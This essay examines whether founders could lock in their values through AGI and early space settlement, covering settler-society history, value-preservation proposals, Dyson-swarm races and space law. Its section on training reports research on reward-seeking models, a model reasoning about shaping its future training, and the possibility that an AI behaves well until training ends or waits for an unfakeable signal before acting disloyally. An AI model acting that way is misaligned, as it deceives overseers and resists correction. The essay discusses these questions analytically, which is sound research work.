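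Norse settlers from Iceland founded farms in Greenland around 985. They probably never numbered more than a few thousand. For over four centuries they kept cattle, built stone churches and sold walrus ivory to Europe. The last written record of them is of a wedding in 1408. Their settlements were empty by about 1450, while the Inuit, who lived mainly by hunting at sea, survived. A colder climate, falling demand for ivory and fewer visiting ships may all have contributed to the Norse decline. The settlers had preserved much of their founders' way of life, but a society that small had little protection against bad luck.

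At the Cape, the Dutch East India Company stopped helping settlers to emigrate in 1707. The colony had fewer than 20,000 free colonists when Britain seized it in 1795, almost a century and a half after its founding. Their descendants kept a language derived from Dutch and led South Africa for most of the twentieth century. This was a remarkable recovery for a conquered group, but their power was limited to one region and ended in 1994.

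Carthage outgrew the city that founded it. Settlers from Tyre, in what is now Lebanon, established it on the coast of Tunisia, traditionally in 814 BC. As Tyre came under foreign rule, Carthage built an empire across the western Mediterranean. It then fought three wars against Rome, a rival unconnected to either city, and in 146 BC the Romans destroyed Carthage and enslaved the survivors. Some people in North Africa still spoke its language more than five centuries later, but they lived under Roman law.

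### Is American power a founder effect?

The influence of the United States as a world power is a founder effect to the extent that different founding settlers would have produced a power with different values or institutions. Its power alone does not show this, because any large settler society with the same farmland, coal and ocean barriers might have become powerful.

Some features of American society date from the colonial period and are good candidates for founder effects. Americans still speak English, use a legal system derived from English common law and elect legislatures under written constitutions, although most of their ancestors came from outside England.

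Much else about the American system changed before the United States was strong enough to export it. In 1790 nearly one person in five was enslaved, and the Constitution protected slaveholders' property. If the country had become as powerful as it was in 1945 with those rules intact, it would have spread a very different system. It took a civil war to end slavery. More than 30 million immigrants arrived in the century after 1820, bringing Catholicism, Judaism and European labour politics to a largely Protestant country. Federal spending was around 2 or 3% of national output in the years before 1914, rose above 40% during the Second World War and never returned to its old level.

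The constitution MacArthur's staff drafted for Japan reflects these changes. Many of the drafters supported Roosevelt's New Deal. They chose a parliamentary system under an emperor rather than a presidential one, and they guaranteed equality between the sexes, which the US Constitution still does not do explicitly. Much of what they exported had entered American politics less than 20 years earlier, and some of it had never been part of the American system.

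### How far any settler society has come

History has many examples of the first two of the four links between a settlement and a civilization: founders who differed from their home society, and newcomers who copied them. The third link, survival, is less common, and in the American case it came with major revisions. The fourth, growth beyond every rival, is rarer still. The United States achieved this for about a century, but it never removed its rivals or brought them all under its rules. Even its monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only from 1945 to 1949.

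By 2025 China's economy was larger than America's after adjusting for price differences. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output on this measure, the United States 14.6% and the euro area 11.4%. China's government rejects competitive elections, which Americans have held since before independence.

There are therefore historical examples of roughly three of the four links, but of the fourth only in part and for a limited time. No settler society has imposed its founders' values on every powerful country, even for a decade. MacAskill's suggestion that the American founders might still steer the long-term future depends on AI imposing their values that widely, which two centuries of extraordinary growth did not do.

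## Whether AI could copy founders' values exactly

Founders have always had to rely on other people to carry out their wishes after they died. The Puritans of Massachusetts relied on ministers, and the framers of the US Constitution relied on judges, but neither group could decide what its successors would believe. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove this dependence. They think institutions run by AGI systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

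They claim only that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but they don't need it to be superhuman. The argument has four steps:

1. Founders store a detailed specification of their goals in a digital mind.
2. Error correction and spare copies protect that mind from damage.
3. AGI systems that share the goals do all the work the institution needs.
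4. When people or AI systems dispute what a goal means, the institution restarts the original mind and asks it.

### Storing goals in a mind

Writing records only a small part of what its author thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a technology that appeared centuries later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest founders could leave behind whole-brain emulations, working digital copies of their brains, which could answer such questions. If emulation proved too difficult, a newly designed AI could discuss hard cases with the founders at length and learn to predict their answers.

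### Protecting it from damage

Digital data consists of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a repair can restore a damaged bit exactly. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a bit is wrong with a probability p of 1%, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With nine copies, five or more have to be wrong at once, which happens about one time in 80 million.

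This protection lasts only if someone keeps comparing the copies. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping every year. If a custodian compares nine copies every year and corrects any that disagree with the majority, the chance of losing the bit within a century is about one in 800,000. If nobody compares them until the century ends, the chance is about one in three.

A mind contains many bits, so it needs more copies. With 25 copies and yearly repairs, the chance that any of a million billion bits goes wrong in a given year is about one in 20,000. Real hardware is far more reliable than this example assumes, and existing error-correcting codes need much less storage than plain repetition.

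The calculation depends on errors being independent. An earthquake that destroys a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to keep copies in many distant places and replace any it lost. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe out the stored goals. A chain of digital copies need not lose anything, unlike a chain of small human foundings, which loses some of the original diversity at every step.

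### Running the institution

An AGI system is aligned with a goal if it pursues the goal competently and fails only by accident. Finnveden and colleagues think founders would find alignment easier than AI developers do today. They would need to align only human-level systems. An institution with no serious rivals could also ban competing AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods. The founders might even accept an AI whose values were merely close to their own, since many generations of human successors would copy those values less accurately.

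Even an aligned system's goals might drift. Error correction protects stored data, but it can't prevent changes that come from correctly processing new information. A working AI has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with its knowledge, as people's seem to be, learning could alter them. To limit this drift, the institution could often reset its systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, it could start several copies of the original mind, describe the case to each in a different order, and compare their answers.

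In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares restarting a founder's stored mind to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution. But Madison and Hamilton, who wrote most of the essays defending the Constitution, disagreed in 1791 about whether it allowed Congress to charter a national bank. Madison thought it did not, yet as president in 1816 he signed a law creating one. Restarting a founder's mind can show what he believed when he stored it, but not whether a later change of mind was drift or better judgment.

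Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storage and defence than about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they concede they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens.

### Founders who do not die

AI could also change who holds power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies might not cooperate, though, and might well purge one another. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people have partly selfish goals, so each copy would want its own happiness. A newly designed AI that cared only about the founders' goals would avoid this problem.

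It is unclear how much death has limited past rulers. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

| What weakened earlier founders' control | Example | Proposed AI remedy |
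|---|---|---|
| Leaders died or retired | Duplessis in Quebec, Menzies in Australia | Leaders that do not age |
| Children did not share their parents' beliefs | Massachusetts | New minds designed to hold chosen values |
| Teachers and officials changed their views | Harvard | Frequent tests and resets |
| Nobody could consult the founders | The United States | A stored original to restart |

Designing new minds may be the most powerful of these remedies. MacAskill suggests a future dictator might not need to watch the population, because its members would have been built to support the regime. He also thinks moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. If so, even well-meaning founders could stop that progress by designing successors who agreed with them.

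### Lock-in escape velocity

Founders would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can make themselves secure for ten years, then use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because the leaders extend their security before it runs out. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has AI that makes permanent lock-in possible.

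The idea works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each. They then have about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, a little over 10,000 years, and the chance keeps falling towards zero after that. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of keeping power forever. Nothing guarantees that the risk will fall like this. Quebec's church dominated the province's schools for almost 90 years and then lost most of its control within a decade.

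MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, whose values might become permanent if their country led the transition to AGI. But someone would have to decide which values the AI should enforce, because today's Constitution includes amendments the framers never saw, such as the one that abolished slavery. The people who gave the AI its instructions would be founders at least as much as Madison was. If they told it to accept future amendments, they would be preserving a procedure rather than a fixed set of values. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

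### Selection among space colonies

Finnveden and colleagues argue that the same methods would work in space. If every expedition had stable values, each could keep the original values even after distance made communication impossible.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He modelled colonists who land at a star, build up resources and send out "seeds", ships that start further colonies. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies make their own decisions, and that nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed stars. Under these conditions, colonists who stay behind to build a comfortable society lose the frontier to those who use as many resources as they need to keep moving at the fastest sustainable speed.

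At the leading edge of Hanson's model, on average only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to start another colony. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences chase the frontier instead of settling down. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. The first colonists' other values would make little difference, because faster colonists would replace any who let those values slow them down.

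Shulman argued in 2012 that expansion need not favour ruthless values. Colonists who wanted to create happy lives could expand almost as fast as ruthless ones, and start creating those lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies available. The instructions for doing so might add a billionth to the data each probe carried and slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time a ruthless civilization had travelled 10 billion light years, the other would be only a hundredth of a light year behind. In an endless universe even that gap would eventually matter, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel.

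Hanson agreed that patient colonists could compete, but thought they would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

Their disagreement depends heavily on how often values change. If every colony starts with the same patient values and keeps them, selection has no differences in values to act on. Hanson conceded in an April 1998 email discussion that it was not clear how much mutation such colonists would have. Digital copying could make accidental mutations extremely rare, but colonies that kept learning could still come to want different things.

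The number of generations also matters. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which colonists make short hops and selection has many generations to act, with long-range settlement, which needs only a few. If ruthless colonies produced 1% more successors than others in each generation, their numbers relative to the others would grow by about 10% over ten generations and about 21,000-fold over 1,000.

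Founders could try to prevent this selection by enforcing common rules. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Enforcing rules at the frontier would be hard. Hanson explained in another email that colonists in his model already move at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Founders who wanted to control their colonies would therefore have to give them reliable values before they left.

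### Whether training produces the intended values

The argument is weakest here. Perfect storage and error correction would preserve whatever goal an AI actually has, which may not be the goal its founders intended.

Developers can't write values directly into today's AI models. They shape a model's values partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help find the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

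A trait can spread even if no grader rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. If no action showed the trait at all, it could not spread. The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

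change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z measures the trait, w measures success and Cov is their covariance, meaning how far they rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. These answers score 0.6 on average and the others 0.4, but only because the flattering ones also happen to be more thorough. The covariance is 0.05 and the average score is 0.5, so flattery rises by 10 percentage points, to 60%. If the scores stay the same, it reaches about 88% after five rounds, though nobody wanted flattery.

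Training can have its own founder effect. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's starting traits influence which traits later training strengthens, much as early draws from Pólya's urn influence later ones.

Researchers worry about a trait called reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever earns a high score instead of the intended task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They found that later versions sided more with their grader when they believed it wanted something different from their users or developers. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model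 Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

There is also evidence that training can produce good traits. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour more broadly. They succeeded with one open model, which improved even on subjects outside the training, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Founders could probably instil broad tendencies with methods like these, but a charter meant to last a million years would need far more precision.

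A model might also influence its own training. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, without being prompted, about how its actions will shape later models. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Founders might welcome an AI that guarded its values. But if those values were wrong, the AI could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well until training ended.

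That possibility weakens the plan to verify loyalty by testing. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Finnveden and colleagues expect that testers as capable as the AI would spot clues that could give a test away. They admit that an AI could still wait for a signal the testers can't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, before acting disloyally. Tools that reveal what an AI is thinking might solve this problem, but it is uncertain how well they will work on future systems.

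### Copies that interpret the same goal differently

Even if founders instil the right goal, colonies may interpret it differently. Suppose two colonies have identical instructions to govern democratically, and each later creates millions of artificial minds. One colony gives them the vote and the other does not. An error check would show no difference between the instructions, and both colonies could honestly claim to be following them. Even within a single colony, Massachusetts, Winthrop and the freemen drew opposite conclusions from the same charter.

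Starting with exact copies of an AI would not be enough to preserve founders' values exactly, because identical systems can diverge as they keep learning. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times, using the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. Every run ended up somewhat different. One model claimed to be the "Guardian Angel of China", while others claimed to have feelings. Zhong calls this a toy project, and no careful founder would let an AI score itself without any criteria.

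Finnveden and colleagues would settle disagreements by having one central authority interpret the goal. Local systems would only have to follow its rulings, which is easier to check than whether each has understood a complicated set of values. But a colony 1,000 light years away would wait at least 2,000 years for an answer. For colonies too far away to consult the central authority, Finnveden and colleagues suggest fixing rules in advance for settling differences if the colonies later meet. By then, each colony might have lived under its own interpretation for millions of years, and the colonies could also disagree about what the rules meant.

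The institution could avoid many disputes by refusing to consider new philosophical questions, or even stopping technological progress so that new situations rarely arose. Finnveden and colleagues think complete stagnation would make stability on Earth much easier, but stopping too early could leave a civilization unable to escape the planet's eventual destruction. Stagnation would also be a poor strategy for founders who still needed to outgrow rivals.

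## Whether the first to settle space could dominate it

The United States took more than a century of births, immigration and foreign loans to outgrow its rivals. Space settlers might do it in years with self-replicating industry, meaning mines, power plants and factories that together build more of the same. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes such a system by its doubling time, which is how long it takes to double both its machinery and its electric power using local materials.

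### Why a lead compounds

If two rivals have the same doubling time and one starts earlier, the leader's capacity exceeds the other's by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A settler with a one-year lead has twice the capacity of the second settler if capacity doubles every year, and about 4,000 times as much if it doubles every month. The ratio stays the same for as long as both keep growing at that rate, much as New France never closed the gap with the British colonies.

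Growth stops when resources run out. If two builders mined the same planet until nothing was left, a one-year lead would give the leader two-thirds of it if their operations doubled every year, and 99.98% if they doubled every month.

Better technology can cancel a lead. A leader who doubles every year and starts a year early is one doubling ahead, but a rival who doubles every six months would catch up within a year of starting.

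### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how quickly machines could turn the planet Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They made five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
2. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
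3. A tenth of the power lifts material into space, and the rest processes it or goes to waste.
4. Turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and remove most of its mass in the last four years.

The five years are a processing delay. Capacity doubles much faster, about every seven or eight months, because sunlight near Mercury is so strong that each square metre of collector could lift enough material in a year for more than 100 others. Some 55 doublings turn one square kilometre into a full swarm. If processing took one year instead of five, capacity would double in a little over two months, and the whole job would take roughly ten years.

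The last stage looks much too fast, however. The figures imply that the machines would use about 10^23 watts at Mercury during the final four years. If only 1% of that became heat at the surface, the ground would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate it away. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the planet's core could be a problem. Builders could spread the heat by mining many asteroids, or work more slowly. But any bottleneck that the leader reaches first gives rivals time to catch up, which makes a head start less valuable.

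Other estimates are more cautious. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposed building collectors on Mars and estimated that they could supply Earth's energy about fifty years after the first launch. It assumed a large spacecraft would land on Mars in 2024, but none did. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* judged that a fully robotic, independent factory was beyond current technology and might come only in the very distant future, so astronauts would have to guide the early ones. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects self-replicating machines much sooner. Nobody has built one that can copy itself from raw rock, so the doubling time, which determines how much a lead matters, is still a guess.

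### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg then asked how much energy it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a "replicator" able to land on an asteroid and build an industrial base from it. They assumed the replicator would weigh 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak tree. Magnetic guns powered by the swarm would launch the probes, which would need their own rockets only to slow down.

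| How the probe slows down | Launch mass | Share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The boldest assumption here is that a 30-gram machine can rebuild an industrial civilization. If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes, the upper limit considered, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short compared with journeys of millions of years.

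A speck of dust could also destroy one of the fastest probes. About 31 probes would have to leave for each of the most distant galaxies for one to be expected to arrive, which Armstrong and Sandberg rounded up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion probes per galaxy.

They conclude that the first civilization to expand would have a significant advantage. Between rivals from the same planet, though, a small head start would matter only for nearby stars, because speed matters far more over long distances. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, about 26,000 years before one travelling at 98%. A leader who rushed out slightly slower probes could lose almost everything beyond the nearest stars to a rival who spent a century improving the design.

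If both sides have equally fast ships, whoever starts expanding first is hard to overtake. Pursuers would have to stop and build new ships just as the leaders did, so they could not catch the leaders in every direction at once. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years.

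### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

One model of how a single actor could take control of humanity's long-term future divides the contest into three stages. In the first, someone gains control of Earth's resources, most likely through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun, where someone could win by controlling a Dyson swarm. If several powers share the Sun, they compete to reach the galaxy's other stars. The model includes a guess that the first stage will determine about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third.

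In this model, the Sun matters more than other stars because whoever owns the swarm around it could launch more and faster ships than anyone else. A rival who left early for Alpha Centauri might need a laser in the solar system to push the ship, and the swarm's owner could block the beam.

A small part of a swarm might be enough. The model's author says that 0.1% of one would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth, but this figure is wrong whether it refers to human power use or to the sunlight that reaches Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^23 watts. That is about 20 billion times present human power use, which Ellery puts at 20 × 10^12 watts, and about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Inefficient collectors would reduce both ratios, but a rival confined to Earth would still be far outmatched.

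The author also calculates that a swarm's collecting area would grow about 80-fold in four years. If the leader had started with $500 million, a rival four years behind would need $40 billion to catch up. A large state could afford that, if it could launch so much equipment at once. At the same growth rate, a rival eight years behind would need $3.2 trillion, which would strain any government.

However, a latecomer could put collectors closer to the Sun and shade the first builder's. At half the distance, surrounding the Sun takes only a quarter of the collector area, so the latecomer would need less material. This race towards the Sun would end only when the collectors became too hot to work. The first builder could still gain by occupying the best orbits, because only a limited number of collector belts can fit into a swarm without crossing (Centauri Dreams, *Megastructures*, 2025).

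### Attack and defence between stars

Arriving first is worth little if settlers can't hold what they take. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, and only trade or gifts would change the original division. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

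The physics gives some support to this idea, but mostly at larger distances. Beren (2025) imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each home to a civilization able to use its whole galaxy's energy. He considered three weapons:

- Lasers would strike without warning and could destroy a planet almost instantly. But their aim would be millions of years out of date, so they would miss any habitat that kept changing course at random.
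- Projectiles moving at close to light speed could steer towards their targets. Defenders would have time to see them coming, and would need only to push them slightly off course.
- Invasion ships would have to slow down, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years.

Beren concludes that a prepared defender would need far fewer resources than the attacker, and that conquest would use up more resources than it gained. But much of the defender's advantage comes from distance. The table compares Andromeda with the nearest star system, which is about 4.2 light years away.

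| | Andromeda | Nearest star system |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a laser's aim when it hits | 5 million years | 8.4 years |
| Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 278,000 years | 5.6 months |
| Warning of a projectile at 99% of light speed | 25,000 years | 15 days |

These warning times assume that defenders see the launch. Beren calls warfare between neighbouring solar systems "much more finely balanced", though he thinks defenders would keep a small advantage. Gwern's *Colder War* describes a grimmer possibility, in which defenders do not see ships moving at a fraction of light speed until it is too late.

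Preparation matters as much as distance. In Beren's analysis, the safest civilization has scattered itself across billions of moving habitats, though this takes some energy and slows communication. A young settlement would have only a few bases on a planet, or a swarm around a star, all on orbits that an enemy could predict. Beren expects short wars early in a galaxy's history, when rival settlers arrive at about the same time. First settlers would therefore be weakest while the division of territory was still undecided.

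Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites have shifted the balance around Earth towards defence. But defenders in space have few places to hide and no mountains to fortify.

The paper that presents the three-stage model includes a guess that a defending star system would need only a fifth, or perhaps a twentieth, of an attacker's resources. Even the larger advantage would not save a settlement from an attacker with 4,000 times its resources, a gap that a one-year lead would produce if resources doubled every month. A defensive advantage could preserve a division among powers of similar size, but it would do much less for a small power against a leader far ahead of it.

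### Whether Earth settles the contest first

The race for the Sun may never happen, because one country might already dominate the world economy. Davidson (2025) explores how the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI*. It might do so without attacking anyone, although Forethought's summary sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

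One argument relies on superexponential growth, in which an economy's growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. By the time the first reaches 1,200, the second has reached only about 109, and the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 92%. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%.

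Davidson suspects that Earth has room for enough growth of this kind to settle the contest before anyone needs resources from space. The sunlight reaching Earth carries almost 9,000 times as much power as people now use, enough for about 13 doublings of energy use. With monthly doubling, a country one year ahead could complete nearly all of them before its rival began. But the leader would have to cover much of the planet with its industry, including land and sea that belong to other countries. Expanding into space would let it keep growing without taking anyone's territory.

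Another objection is that if a year's delay could be decisive, any government able to build self-replicating factories would start at once. A weaker country might still gain a lead by concentrating on space while stronger ones competed on Earth, or by disguising a swarm as an asteroid mine. In the three-stage model, such a disguise has only about a 20% chance of working. Even that may be too high, because the necessary machines do not exist and a crash programme to develop them would be hard to hide.

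A large lead would therefore have to come mainly from better technology. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argued that such a lead could last longer than in the past, because once AI systems did all the sensitive research, spies would have no human experts to recruit. The reader thought that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start and the rest of the world neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. These conditions would be hard to meet, because a country about to gain permanent dominance gives all the others a reason to do both.

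### Why being first on Mars may not matter much

Without very advanced AI, a Mars colony would probably depend on Earth for decades. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, early colonies might need to import their more expensive equipment from Earth. Even a small need for imports would prevent compounding growth unless Earth sent more each year. If a colony made 99% of its equipment by weight and imported the other 1%, then 1,000 tonnes of imports a year would support at most 100,000 tonnes of new equipment a year, however fast the colony's machines could copy themselves.

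Whoever controlled shipments to a Mars colony would control its growth. Ships can reach Mars efficiently only about every 26 months, so missing a single delivery could be serious. Whoever controls the space between Earth and the Moon in 2050 might therefore have more influence over Mars in 2100 than whoever had put the most people on Mars by 2040.

Zelinsky's doctrine supports this view because it attributes lasting influence to the first group able to sustain itself. A base that cannot survive without outside supplies has not met that condition. If the colonists' sponsor also controlled the supply route, however, whether the base could sustain itself would make little difference. Advanced AI could also shorten the period of dependence to a few years by designing factories that needed no imports.

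### One founder or many powers

A group that dominated the solar system might not control its settlements around other stars, because they would be too far away to wait for its instructions. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes a type of probe called a "Founder", whose AI would make its own decisions and use local resources to build a settlement ready for people.

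The result could be many independent powers that all descend from one founding group. Whether they still resembled that group would depend on how well their AI preserved its values.

Central control would be even harder if defence were easier than attack, because a star system that could resist invasion by rivals could also resist the government that founded it. Founders who wanted every settlement to follow their rules would therefore have to select the settlers before they left, much as Massachusetts once controlled who could join the colony.

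Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a dominant institution might have to bar unauthorised departures. Catching people after they left would be difficult. A ship travelling at 99.9% of light speed would need about 110 years to catch one that had left a year earlier at 99%, even if the pursuers knew its direction. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the best way to prevent escape would be to reach other galaxies first and leave "police probes" there. To stop its own dissidents from settling most of the reachable universe, a government could therefore have to colonise it first.

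A ban would be easiest to enforce while a launch took a large share of the available energy. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, sending one five-kilogram antimatter probe would take as much energy as humanity now uses in nearly four days. A thousandth of the Sun's output could supply that energy in far less than a second, so small groups might then be able to launch probes. If the authorities stopped 99.9% of attempts, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeded.

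## Who could found space settlements, and under what law

For now, very few organisations could send settlers into space. The most likely founders are SpaceX, NASA with its partners, and China working with Russia. All of them now plan to build on the Moon before Mars.

### SpaceX

Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a University of Cambridge working paper, calculate that SpaceX launched close to 80% of all the mass that reached orbit in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014. But 72% of its launches carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service. If every SpaceX launch carried the same mass, excluding Starlink lowers the company's share to about 53% worldwide, and from 94% to about 81% within the United States. Starlink launches are heavier than most, so both adjusted shares are probably a little too high.

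Starlink also helps explain SpaceX's lead. A reusable rocket pays for itself only if it flies often, and SpaceX created demand for flights by launching thousands of its own satellites. Starlink's profits, about $4.4 billion in 2025, help pay for new rockets.

SpaceX could supply a settlement's transport, communications and AI, since it bought xAI, which makes the Grok AI models, in February 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, held 85.1% of the votes before the company went public in June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that lets him choose the whole board as long as he holds a majority of the votes. Unlike the freemen of Massachusetts, who could vote Winthrop out, settlers who owned SpaceX shares could not vote Musk out.

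The board has also granted Musk a billion shares. To receive all of them, he must bring the company to a market value of $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Fortune (2026) valued the award at $165 billion, or $165,000 per settler, based on the share price on 22 June. The milestones include the colony's size but not how it is governed.

SpaceX gave investors no date for the colony. It warned them that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technology and may not be commercially viable (Reuters, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). Musk's own dates have slipped. He once planned to send five uncrewed Starships, the company's largest rocket, to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would first build a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he estimated could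 take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars (SpacePolicyOnline, *Musk Embraces the Moon*). Starship has since reached orbit, but it must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to either place (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026).

### The government programmes

NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. It plans to practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin in Earth orbit in summer 2027 and to land people on the Moon in 2028, according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026). The first launch for its base near the Moon's south pole is due by the end of 2026. ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026) gives 2032 as the target for a permanent human presence.

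China aims to land people on the Moon by 2030, and Moon Monday's *Achievements and shortfalls in global lunar exploration this half year* describes steady progress toward that goal. China and Russia also plan to build an International Lunar Research Station, within 100 km of the lunar south pole according to DW. According to China Daily, a basic version should be in place around 2030 and would run by itself for long periods, with short human visits.

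A station like that would not be a first effective settlement in Zelinsky's sense, because nobody would live there long enough to raise children. NASA's base probably won't be one at first either. Both could still set precedents about who may use the Moon's ice, since the programmes are aiming for the same few polar sites.

### What space law leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have joined, lets every country explore space. It forbids any country to make the Moon or a planet its own by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. Governments are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise them. A government also keeps jurisdiction over any spacecraft on its register and over the crew. An American company's first base would therefore be under American law from the day it landed.

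These rules suit a ship or a small base better than a city. A habitat that settlers build from Martian rock is never launched, so it is unclear whether any country could register it. It is also unclear whose law would cover a child born there, or a dispute between neighbours from different countries' bases. The treaty has no rules on how settlers should choose their leaders, and it created no body to enforce its rules. Any member can leave with a year's notice.

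The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets US citizens own and sell resources they extract in space. A company would own a tonne of ice it had mined, but not the deposit the ice came from. That distinction may mean little if the company's machines cover the whole deposit. The act does not specify who may mine a site first or how to govern the people living beside the mine.

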